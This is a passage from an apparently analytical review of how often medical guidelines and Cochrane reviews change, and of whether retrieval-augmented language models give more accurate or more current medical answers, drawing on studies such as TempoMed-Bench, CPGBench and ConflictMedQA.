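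Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) report a much higher figure in *Facts Fade Fast*. To test language models for outdated medical knowledge, they collected the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024 and used a language model to turn each into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. They found more than one version of the review for 1,535 questions, and the verdict had changed for 512 of those (33%). Two annotators checked all 512 by hand.

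Most of these changes are not reversals. For example, in 2011 reviewers reached no conclusion on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and said that large, well-designed trials were needed to find out. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small.

The published totals show how common this is. Before the change, 237 of the 512 questions had the verdict "not enough information", and afterwards 160 did. Every question in the set changed its verdict, so all of the first 237 must have moved to a definite answer, and all of the later 160 must have come from one. That leaves 115 that went directly from supported to refuted or the other way:

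- 237 (46%) went from insufficient evidence to a definite answer.
- 160 (31%) went from a definite answer to insufficient evidence.
- 115 (22%) went from one definite answer to the opposite one.

Only the last group, 7.5% of the 1,535 questions, are reversals in the ordinary sense. The other two groups still matter to someone relying on an old version. A chatbot that repeats a withdrawn "yes" gives a woman false confidence, and one that repeats an outdated "nobody knows" may lead her to miss a treatment that works.

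The 33% also covers a longer history than the other counts. Questions had an average of 2.85 versions, or nearly two updates, so the rate is roughly 20% per update, close to the 17% that French and colleagues found where there were new studies. Vladika and colleagues classed 12,122 reviews as never updated, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% that Bashir's team found updated within about seven years. Vladika's team probably missed many pairs when matching old and new versions, so the true number of changed verdicts may be well above 512.

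### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What counted as change | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Guideline now advises against a practice and puts nothing in its place | 1990–2019 | 11 reversals in 129 guidelines |
| Neuman and colleagues | Class I recommendation weakened or contradicted; omitted | Published 1998–2007, revised 2006–2013 | 9.2%; 10.8% |
| Martínez García and colleagues | Recommendation replaced after an evidence review; deleted | Median 7.2 years | 7.1%; 11.2% |
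| Shekelle and colleagues | New evidence calls for an update of the guideline | 4–8 years | Half by 5.8 years |
| Shojania and colleagues | Signal that a review needs updating | Reviews from 1995–2005 | Half by 5.5 years |
| McFarlane and colleagues | Any update or withdrawal of a recommendation | 2.5 years | Half by 739 days |
| French and colleagues | Substance of a review's conclusion changed | 4 years | 9% of updated reviews |
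| Bastian and colleagues | Major change of conclusion | Updates made in 2003 | 2.8% of updated reviews |
| Bashir and colleagues | Change of conclusion | 2010–2017 | 4% of updates with a pooled main result |
| Vladika and colleagues | Any change between three verdicts | 2000–2024 | 33% of questions with several versions |

Rates of "reversed" advice are low because the new advice has to oppose the old. "Revised" is a broader category that includes advice that has become weaker, narrower or better worded. "Out of date" is broader still, because a document can qualify by leaving something out, even if no issuer has acted.

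A guideline counts as out of date if even one of its recommendations is, so finding that half of guidelines are out of date does not mean that half of their advice is wrong. Suppose that 100 guidelines contain 20 recommendations each, and that 50 of the guidelines have one outdated recommendation while the rest have none. Only 50 of the 2,000 recommendations, or 2.5%, are then outdated. The real share is probably higher, because new evidence often affects several recommendations at once.

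A chatbot usually answers from one passage at a time, so the rates for single recommendations matter most here. If the passage comes from a guideline one edition old, there is perhaps a one in ten chance that the current edition weakens or contradicts it. The current edition also contains errors that nobody has found yet, and we can't count those by comparing editions.

### What predicts whether a recommendation lasts

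The best-documented predictor of whether a recommendation lasts is the type of evidence behind it. In the cardiology guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that panels kept 90.5% of the class I recommendations supported by several randomised trials, 81.0% of those supported by one trial or by observational data, and 73.7% of those supported by opinion. After adjustment for differences between guidelines, recommendations supported by opinion had 3.14 times the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted compared with those supported by several trials. The odds ratio for one trial or observational data was 3.49. The two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the adjusted figures do not show which of these two groups of recommendations is more likely to be lost.

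Even among recommendations backed by several trials, 3.8% were weakened or reversed in the next edition. The American College of Cardiology (2014) explains the pattern by saying that it would normally take several more trials to overturn advice based on several trials, whereas advice based on opinion can change when opinion does.

Few guideline recommendations have the most durable kind of support. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers 76 European and US heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Only 14.1% of their recommendations had the top level of evidence, and 46.0% rested on expert opinion.

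Certainty ratings also help predict how long a conclusion will last, though perhaps only at the top of the scale. In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues compared Cochrane results before and after updates. They concluded that high-certainty evidence is stable, while evidence rated moderate or lower may all be equally unstable. If so, a chatbot should treat a "moderate" rating as a warning that the conclusion may change. In the study by Shojania and colleagues, signals for updating arrived at 2.7 times the rate for cardiovascular topics, and at about twice the rate where the original studies had disagreed.

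This pattern is less clear in two studies of NICE guidelines. Martínez García and colleagues found no clear difference in strength between the recommendations that NICE replaced and those it reviewed and kept, but they had only 105 to compare. In the COVID-19 guidelines, recommendations based on the committee's consensus lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 days for those based on quantitative evidence, the reverse of the usual order.

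Part of the reason is that so many of the consensus recommendations dealt with services, but the gap remains among recommendations on treatment, at 354 days against 205. This is probably because how long a recommendation lasts depends on how much research is under way as well as on how good the existing evidence is. Results from trials of COVID-19 drugs were coming out constantly, so NICE often had reason to revise its advice on them. Nobody was running trials on many of the other questions, so untested advice on them could stay in place indefinitely.

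A recommendation's survival is therefore weak evidence that it is right. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* describes seven treatments for critically ill patients that guidelines recommended or suggested after a promising trial at a single hospital. Since larger trials were done, guidelines have stopped supporting two of them but still suggest the other five, even though the larger trials found no effect on deaths.

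Advice can also outlast the conditions in which it was tested. In early trials, beta-blockers, which slow the heart, clearly reduced deaths after heart attacks, and guidelines gave them a class I recommendation for all heart attack patients. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction with preserved or mildly reduced ejection fraction* points out that those trials came before modern artery-opening procedures and high-intensity statins, yet the recommendation stayed largely unchanged for decades. The 2023 European guidelines called the role of long-term beta-blockers uncertain in patients with normal heart pumping and no heart failure. US guidelines that year introduced a weak recommendation to reassess long-term treatment in these patients.

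## What grounding does to the error rate

If one in twenty of a guideline's recommendations is wrong, a model that copies the guideline faithfully will be wrong about one time in twenty. That can still be a big improvement, because a model answering from memory often makes more mistakes. The two error rates can be combined in a formula.

### Following a source that is usually right

Suppose a model receives one passage that answers the question, and let *s* be the probability that the passage is right. The following rate is the share of cases in which the model adopts the passage's answer. It can differ between right passages (*f*₁) and wrong ones (*f*₀). When the model doesn't follow the passage, it answers from memory. Its memory is right with probability *m*₁ on the questions where the passage is right, and with probability *m*₀ on those where the passage is wrong. The model's accuracy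 is then

*A* = *s*[*f*₁ + (1 − *f*₁)*m*₁] + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*₀)*m*₀

The first term covers right passages. The model is correct if it follows them, and may be correct from memory if it doesn't. The second term covers wrong passages, where the model is correct only if it doesn't follow the passage and its memory is right. The formula assumes that whether the model follows a passage doesn't depend on whether its memory is right.

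A model that always follows has *f*₁ = *f*₀ = 1, so its accuracy is simply *s*. Distrust improves on this only if

(1 − *s*)(1 − *f*₀)*m*₀ > *s*(1 − *f*₁)(1 − *m*₁)

The left side is the share of questions the model answers correctly because it rejects a wrong passage, and the right side is the share it answers incorrectly because it rejects a correct one.

In an invented example, the source answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly (*s* = 0.95). From memory, the model would get 85% of those 950 right, but only 20% of the other 50.

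| Behaviour | *f*₁ | *f*₀ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory alone | 0 | 0 | 81.8% |
| Always follows the source | 1 | 1 | 95.0% |
| Partly distrusts the source | 0.95 | 0.60 | 94.7% |

The partly distrustful model rejects 20 of the 50 wrong passages, but answers only 4 of those questions correctly from memory. It also rejects about 48 right passages and gets 7 of those questions wrong. It therefore answers about 3 fewer questions correctly than a model that accepts every passage, even though it is eight times as likely to reject a wrong passage as a right one. To break even with these numbers, it would have to be about 14 times as likely. A model that ignored one passage in ten at random would do worse still, scoring 93.7%.

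Assuming that the model always follows the source understates the accuracy of a model that can tell when its memory is reliable. If a model rejected passages only when its memory was right, it would lose no correct answers and fix 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 96%. No combination of this source and this memory can do better, because both are wrong on the remaining 40 questions. Perfect judgement about when to distrust the source would therefore add one percentage point to the 13 gained by supplying it.

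With the same following rates, partial distrust gives more accurate answers than always following the source once the source is right less than about 91% of the time. At 85%, in the middle of the rough range for an average accepted practice, always following gives 85.0% accuracy and partial distrust gives 85.6%.

### Why memory is weakest where the source is wrong

An *m*₀ of 0.20 is plausible, even though guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 0.50, because a model's memory isn't independent of the guideline. The model learned medicine from textbooks, review articles, exam questions and patient leaflets, and many of these repeat the guideline or rely on the same trials. A model trained on the medical literature of 1988 would have recommended flecainide after a heart attack even without being given a textbook.

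How low *m*₀ is depends on the kind of source error. If a dosing table has a misplaced decimal point, many other documents give the right dose, and the model will probably give it from memory. If a new trial has made the guideline out of date, the model may have learned about the trial, but older pages recommending the practice could far outnumber the reports of its failure. If nobody has discovered the error yet, hardly anyone has written down the right answer, so *m*₀ may be close to zero. The source errors that most reduce a grounded model's accuracy are therefore often ones it would also make from memory.

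Partial distrust would be worthwhile if *m*₀ were higher. In the example, the partly distrustful model matches the accuracy of always following the source when *m*₀ reaches 0.36. At 0.60 its accuracy is 95.5%, half a percentage point better than always following, and the ceiling rises from 96% to 98%. More recent training data would help with outdated guidelines. To catch undiscovered errors, a model would have to examine the evidence behind a recommendation and notice, for instance, that the trials had measured only a surrogate outcome.

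### What delay does to accuracy

The formula treats *s* as fixed, but a document becomes less accurate as new evidence arrives. If evidence overturns recommendations at a constant rate *r*, the share overturned after *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

A rate of 3% a year is a reasonable illustration. After reviewing the evidence for guideline updates, NICE replaced about 1% of recommendations per year, while roughly 12% of systematic reviews per year showed signs of needing an update. The table shows the share of recommendations that would be out of date at each rate.

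| Source of delay | Average delay | 1% a year | 3% a year | 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index refreshed every month | Half a month | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Model three years past its training data | 3 years | 3.0% | 8.6% | 30% |
| Guideline five years behind the evidence | 5 years | 4.9% | 13.9% | 45% |

In the first two rows, at the 3% rate, replacing a model's three-year-old memory with an index refreshed monthly cuts staleness from 8.6% to 0.1%. But the 0.1% measures only how far the index lags behind the guideline. The guideline also lags behind the evidence, and the two delays add up. If the guideline is five years behind, an index refreshed yearly leaves 15.2% of recommendations out of date on average, and refreshing it monthly lowers this only to 14.0%.

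A model's memory can even be more current than the source. Training text includes journals as well as guidelines, so a model whose training ended three years ago could have read about a four-year-old trial that a guideline panel has yet to consider. Retrieval might then replace a newer answer with an older one. In the formula, these questions have a wrong source and a relatively high *m*₀, which is where following the source adds the most errors.

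### What doctors found when they checked the answers

The formula also assumes that the search finds a passage that answers the question. In the revised version of their study, Kim and colleagues tested how often this happens. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers.

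Eighteen medical students and doctors made 80,482 judgements. Expert answers were broken down into about 1,900 "must-have" statements, the facts an adequate answer needs. Nine medical students compared these statements with the retrieved passages and matched the models' references to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written each answer or whether it had used retrieval.

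Only about 22% of the retrieved passages supported any must-have statement. For nearly a third of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the retrieved passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%, and those that Llama cited covered 22.1%. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell slightly, from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. The answers also became less complete. Models left out some facts they had included when answering from memory if the search hadn't found support for them. Statements that cited irrelevant passages were less often correct.

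The drop from 68% to 62% is 12 answers out of 200, so some of it could be chance. The doctors also agreed only moderately on what counted as factual (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, the same doctor judged all four answers to a question, which makes the comparison fairer. The result is stronger evidence that this kind of retrieval has no large benefit than that it does harm.

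### A better pipeline, and the models it did not help

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix the search. In their improved pipeline, the model drafts an answer from memory, and the system searches with the draft instead of the question. This helps because a patient's description of symptoms may share few words with the passage that explains them. Next, a small model trained on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgements removes passages that don't help. If none remain, the main model answers from memory.

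The researchers tested both pipelines on nine models, using 2,374 questions from five public medical benchmarks. The table lists the models by their accuracy from memory, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | From memory | Conventional retrieval | Improved pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
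| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

Conventional retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. The improved pipeline did better than conventional retrieval for every model, but its advantage over answering from memory generally shrank as the models got stronger and disappeared for the two strongest. GPT-5.4's loss of 1.0 point with the improved pipeline could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.3 to a gain of 0.3). Its loss with conventional retrieval is probably not due to chance, because conventional retrieval also lowered its accuracy on 1,278 difficult cases from the JAMA journals, from 85.4% to 80.4%.

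Weaker models gained more, including on real patients' records. The team gave Llama-3.1-8B the notes from 2,019 dermatology consultations and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. The top-ranked diagnosis matched a documented one 10.5 percentage points more often with the improved pipeline than without retrieval. However, when dermatologists reviewed 40 of the cases, they found that the model had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 with conventional retrieval, 6 with the improved pipeline and 6 without retrieval.

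Searching with a draft answer also lets a mistake in the model's memory determine which sources the model is given. In one child's case, the draft favoured parvovirus B19 infection, so the search looked for passages about parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. A doctor reading the answer would have seen a wrong diagnosis with apparently relevant citations.

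Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what is in the usual medical collections, so retrieved passages add little and irrelevant ones can still mislead. They also point out that their benchmarks rarely involve recently updated guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records. Retrieval should help most with these, because the model can't have learned them in training.

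### Pooled results that favour retrieval

Results pooled across many studies look better for retrieval. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of biomedical studies with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). *RAG-X* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in medical retrieval systems, cites the same figure as a reason for the method's popularity.

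An odds ratio of 1.35 is a modest effect. If it applied to accuracy, it would raise a model from 70% to about 76%, or from 90% to about 92%. Both gains are much smaller than the 13 points in the invented example, where the model always received a relevant passage and followed it. A single pooled figure also does not show how much the effect varies between models and tasks.

The gap is larger in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies. Augmented systems put the right diagnosis first in 52.5% of cases, compared with 35.4% for models on their own. But "augmentation" included AI agents and extra training as well as retrieval, and the two groups contained different systems, so we can't attribute the whole 17-point gap to retrieval. The results also varied widely between studies, and an estimated 99.6% of that variation reflected real differences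 rather than chance (the *I*² statistic).

*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies without pooling their results; 17 of them tested retrieval on its own. Some of the gains were very large. Supplying the European guideline on acute coronary syndrome raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%, though all four percentages would fit a test of only 38 questions. Retrieval raised a trauma radiology chatbot's accuracy at grading injuries from 48% to 87%. It reduced performance in two studies whose documents were noisy or badly organised, and it added little for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

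Only 10 of the 35 studies tested their system on data from outside the original setting. Researchers who build a retrieval system and choose its documents and test questions may get better results than a hospital would with its own questions.

### Why the results disagree

The quality of the search probably explains much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues searched tens of millions of articles and passages, including all of Wikipedia. Vollmer and colleagues searched a single 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer, using questions written to match it. Their search placed the right section among the top five passages 92% of the time.

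Another invented example shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the search finds a relevant passage, *M* the model's overall accuracy from memory, and *d* the accuracy it loses when irrelevant passages distract it. If the model always follows relevant passages, retrieval helps when

*p*(*s* − *M*) > (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose a failed search distracts the model and lowers its accuracy by 6 points. If the search succeeds for two thirds of questions, retrieval helps only when the source is over 3 points more accurate than the model's memory. If it succeeds for 92%, the source needs an advantage of only about half a point. For a weak model, the gap between source and memory is easily large enough in both cases. For a strong model, it may be too small to make up for a poor search.

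Studies of general medical questions fit this account. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) compared several models, search methods and document collections on ten biomedical datasets and found only small, inconsistent gains from retrieval. In *Korean Medical Consultation With Open-Weight Large Language Models*, plain retrieval from a large collection did not significantly improve any of the five models, and two scored lower. When the researchers filtered the results by the documents' metadata, every model improved except the largest, Gemma3:27B.

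Even when the search is good, the gain from grounding depends on the strength of the model. In *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 449 multiple-choice questions from a set that cardiologists use to prepare for board exams, both from memory and with access to 123 guideline and textbook documents. Every model did better with the documents, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. Llama 3.1 8B gained 32.6 points, while DeepSeek R1, which had the highest score from memory (86.9%), gained about 1.2 points, which could be chance.

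Only part of Llama's gain came from medical knowledge in the documents. Without retrieval, it scored about 25%, partly because it tended to choose answer A. Retrieval happened to correct this tendency, which also raised the score.

Some evidence goes against the idea that stronger models gain less. *MRAG* tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that the benefit of retrieval grew slightly with size, which the paper attributes to larger models using documents better in their reasoning. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* also raises the possibility that strong proprietary models use evidence more effectively. Both effects could be real, since models get better at using documents as they improve but also need them less. Better use of documents may matter more within a family of fairly weak models, but by the level of GPT-5.4 the reduced need for them seems to matter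 more, at least on questions about established knowledge.

### When the answer key is the source

The answer key explains some of the largest gains. In the coronary guideline test that Patel and colleagues describe, DeepSeek R1 gained nearly 16 points and GPT-4o gained 21. On the cardiology board questions, DeepSeek R1 gained about 1 point and GPT-4o gained 4. Both tests used the same models and covered the same medical field, so the difference must come from the questions, the documents or the marking. Questions about what a particular guideline recommends are much easier for a model that has been given the guideline.

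Vollmer and colleagues give the fullest account of such a test. They asked 50 questions about the cancer guideline and took the correct answers from it. Five models each answered with and without retrieval, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Retrieval raised accuracy by 0.64 points on average. The gains were 0.94 for Mistral, 0.86 for Qwen3 and 0.72 for GPT-OSS. The gains for DeepSeek (0.36) and GPT-5 (0.30) were smaller and not statistically significant.

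Hallucinations fell much more, from 42% of answers to 4%. Even GPT-5's rate fell from 28% to 4%, which is the best evidence that grounding can help a strong model whose overall accuracy barely changes. The answers also became shorter, averaging 264 words instead of 484, which left less room for mistakes. But the drop in hallucinations persisted after the researchers adjusted for length.

Three surgeons also scored the answers and found a similar improvement in accuracy. Their scores are less convincing because 98.5% of the time they could tell which answers had used the guideline, even after the researchers removed the citations. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the automated judge may share the surgeons' bias, since it was validated against the surgeons' scores. The researchers put most weight on the retrieval logs, which require no judgement but record only whether the system found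 and cited the right section.

Taking the answers from the guideline sets *s* to 1 in the formula. The guideline dated from March 2021, and the researchers ran this comparison in July 2026. At the illustrative 3% a year, newer evidence would have superseded about 15% of its recommendations by then. The researchers counted a claim as a hallucination if it contradicted the guideline's answer, contradicted established knowledge or made up specific details. If a model correctly gave a newer, better treatment from memory, that answer could have counted as a hallucination. Most of the 42% were probably ordinary errors, but the test can't distinguish them from correct answers that contradicted an outdated recommendation.

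Studies commonly score grounded models by their agreement with the sources. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* reports that a grounded model agreed with guidelines in over 95% of scenarios, compared with 60% to 75% for junior clinicians. These guidelines cover a blood test for prostate cancer, and agreement with them doesn't establish that the right men would get the test.

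Scoring answers against a guideline doesn't guarantee a large gain from retrieval, though. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* scored models against a 2021 American guideline on preventing heart infections and found no statistically significant benefit from retrieval. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review, found only one study that had tested retrieval. In that study, retrieval made the system easier to use but not more accurate.

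### Errors that every answer key accepts

Tests with independent answer keys are better, but their keys still come from accepted medical opinion, so a model gets credit for repeating a mistake the whole profession shares. Kim and colleagues, for example, used expert answers, and Tarabanis and colleagues used board questions from the American College of Cardiology, which also writes guidelines.

These tests can therefore show whether grounding brings a model closer to current medical opinion. They can't measure *s*, the chance that the opinion is correct, or *m*₀, because measuring *m*₀ requires knowing where the source is wrong. The 95% in the worked example has to come from studies of reversals and revisions.

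The blind spot also affects how developers train models. Suppose the 1,000 questions all have yes-or-no answers and *m*₀ is 0.60, so partial distrust is slightly more accurate than always following the guideline. With the guideline as the answer key, the partly distrustful model scores 98.1%, and the one that always follows scores 100%. Training a model on these scores would teach it to stop rejecting wrong passages.

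Better scoring requires medical questions where later evidence showed that the accepted answer was wrong. Researchers can then give the model the old guidance, the new guidance or neither, and mark its answers against the later evidence.

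## Tests on guidance that has been revised

Several research groups have built tests from medical recommendations that have changed. Most of these tests use the newest guideline or review as the answer key, so they measure whether a model's answers match current guidance rather than whether they are true. They are still more informative than tests that ignore revisions, because researchers can see whether an answer marked wrong matches the old advice.

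### Outdated answers from memory

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the 512 Cochrane questions whose verdicts had changed. The models were given no documents and had to choose one of the three possible verdicts. The share of answers that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3).

A model choosing at random among three verdicts would pick the outdated one 33% of the time, so this is weaker evidence of outdated memory than it sounds. The scores against the latest verdicts also look like guessing. On macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each verdict and averages the three results, the models scored between 26 and 35 out of 100, and random answers would score about 33. The models clearly didn't know the current verdicts, but the old verdicts may explain only some of their mistakes.

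The models' explanations are better evidence. One question was whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease. Mistral 24B answered that they do and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review supported a change in practice, but in the 2023 version the reviewers rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty and called for more large trials. Anyone who checked the citation would have found a real review that agreed with Mistral's answer.

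Vladika and colleagues also looked for a cause in OLMo 2's public training text. They searched it for the title of every review in their collection and found that older reviews generally appeared more often, probably because websites and later papers have had more time to mention them. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training data ran into 2023, so the training cutoff can't explain most of that decline.

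All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models with a benchmark called TempoMed-Bench. They used language models to trace successive guidelines from the same society, find recommendations that had changed, and turn 721 of the changes into exam-style questions. Each question names the society and the year of the guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible distractors and "I don't know".

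| Model | Current | Outdated | Distractor | Don't know or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with 64% for Llama-3.1-8B and 33% for a random pick among the three wrong recommendations. Llama-3.1-8B made more mistakes of every kind.

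GPT-5's 70.7% also affects the earlier calculation of when a model should distrust its source. The worked example assumed that a model's memory would be right on only 20% of the questions where the source was wrong. If the source is wrong because the index holds a superseded edition, a strong model's memory may be right much more often, and always following the source would discard many correct answers. The multiple-choice format somewhat inflates the 70.7%, and the result doesn't apply to errors that nobody has discovered.

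### Whether a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually, roughly in a straight line, from older guidelines to newer ones, with no sudden drop at the cutoff date that developers usually give for a model's training data. They suggest that recent guidance appears less often in training text than established guidance, which fits what Vladika and colleagues found in OLMo's data.

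*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026) reports a much sharper change. The study used 363 multiple-choice questions on differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guidelines. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data probably extended past the second version, all scored over 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, which had earlier cutoffs, did much worse.

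The study attributes the difference to fresher data, but the models with later cutoffs were also generally more capable, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The subject probably matters too. Newspapers, hospitals and governments wrote constantly about COVID-19 treatment, so new advice could have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data within months. Few people outside the specialty write about a change in, say, the follow-up of a rare tumour. A model may therefore not have learned a revision even if it was published before the model's cutoff date.

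Models are even worse at identifying which guidance applied at a given time. Guan and colleagues reworded their questions to ask about the earlier guideline, so the outdated option was correct. Accuracy on these historical questions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on current guidance. In another test, they asked whether a model agreed with the old and new recommendations in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5's answers switched in the year of the revision, as they should, in 3.6% of cases. Most of its answers moved back and forth between neighbouring years with no clear pattern.

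This matters to a doctor reviewing a patient's treatment from 2019, who needs to know what the guideline recommended then. It also makes asking a model "Is this still current?" an unreliable check when the model answers from memory.

### Recommendations without their sources

A reader can check whether advice is current by looking up the guideline it came from, but models answering from memory rarely name the right one. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes CPGBench, a benchmark built from 32,155 recommendations in 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. A language model wrote a conversation between a clinician and a patient around each recommendation.

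Eight models read the conversations to identify the recommendation and the title of the guideline behind it. They identified 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations, but only 3.6% to 29.7% of the titles. GPT-5 identified the most titles.

The high figures for recommendations overstate how well the models could produce them unaided, because the clinician had already applied the recommendation in the conversation. Tan and colleagues therefore also cut off each conversation just before the clinician gave the advice and had the model reply instead. The share of replies consistent with the guideline ranged from 21.8% for Llama3-8B to 63.2% for GPT-5. Some of the other replies may have been reasonable, since a doctor can sensibly ask another question before recommending anything.

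CPGBench covers both revised and unchanged recommendations, which can make a model look more current than it is. GPT-4o followed some guidelines published after its own release, so the researchers inspected 20 of these cases. Some of the recommendations repeated earlier advice. For example, the 2024–2025 US flu guideline recommends yearly vaccination for everyone aged six months or older without contraindications, as the 2022–2023 edition did. Other recommendations mainly required tact, such as encouraging a reluctant person with a gambling problem to seek help. In one case, the guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp, but the grading model accepted a general mention of immunotherapy.

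### What search and extra training add

An obvious remedy for a model's outdated memory is to let it search. Guan and colleagues tried two systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, that let a model search biomedical databases and use what it finds.

| Model | Search system | Current guidance | Earlier guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
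| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The abstract summarises the effect of search as −3.15% to 14.14%. These are percentage points, and they come from different tasks. The largest loss was for GPT-5 with Biomni on current guidance, and the largest gain was for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse on earlier guidance. On current guidance, which is what most patients need, the best improvement was 5.6 points. (The scores without search are higher than in the previous table, probably because the main test also included reshuffled versions of each question.)

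In one failure, the system found the right guideline for a rare tumour of the digestive tract, but a web search also brought in other documents, and the model answered incorrectly. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicts between the documents. They give only this example, so it isn't clear how often such conflicts cause errors.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested seven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on newly revised guidelines. Unaided, the models' answers followed the revised guidance 70.9% of the time on average. Putting the revised guideline in the prompt raised that average by 15.0 points, to about 86%. Web search raised it by 4.6 points, less than a third as much. Every model scored well below its unaided result when given the superseded edition.

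An old document can therefore be worse than none. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines cases where a model answers correctly from memory, then changes its answer after reading outdated evidence. Using the documents' dates during retrieval consistently reduced this problem, as long as the dates were reliable. The date on a whole guideline is often unreliable, as NICE's updates showed.

Retrieving the right text may not be enough if the user's question already contains the wrong advice. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested this with 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines. They wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each by hand, for instance by changing an age limit or replacing a drug, then used a language model to work both versions into 4,290 patient scenarios. The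 published paper calls this benchmark ConflictMedQA, and an early version calls it DriftMedQA.

GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. Its average of 65% was the best of the seven models tested, though a model that approved everything would have scored 50%. The researchers also measured how often a model contradicted itself:

conflict ratio = pairs where it endorses both versions / pairs where it endorses at least one

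Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.70 when Wu and colleagues supplied the two current recommendations that best matched each scenario. The search had found the right recommendation for 92% of scenarios, so it was not the main problem. The altered versions often differed from the real ones by only a few words, and the model may have taken a passage on the same subject as confirmation.

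They then tried preference tuning, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. Alone, it left Llama's ratio almost unchanged at 0.43, but combined with retrieval it lowered the ratio to 0.26. For Ministral-8B, the combination lowered the ratio from 0.34 to 0.10.

These improvements may not carry over to real revisions. Wu and colleagues tuned the models until they got all 195 pairs right, and the test scenarios used the same pairs. The models learned to apply recommendations they had memorised, but they might not handle a new revision any better. The altered recommendations had also never been official advice. Real superseded advice has appeared in textbooks and on web pages for years, so it would probably be harder for a model to reject.

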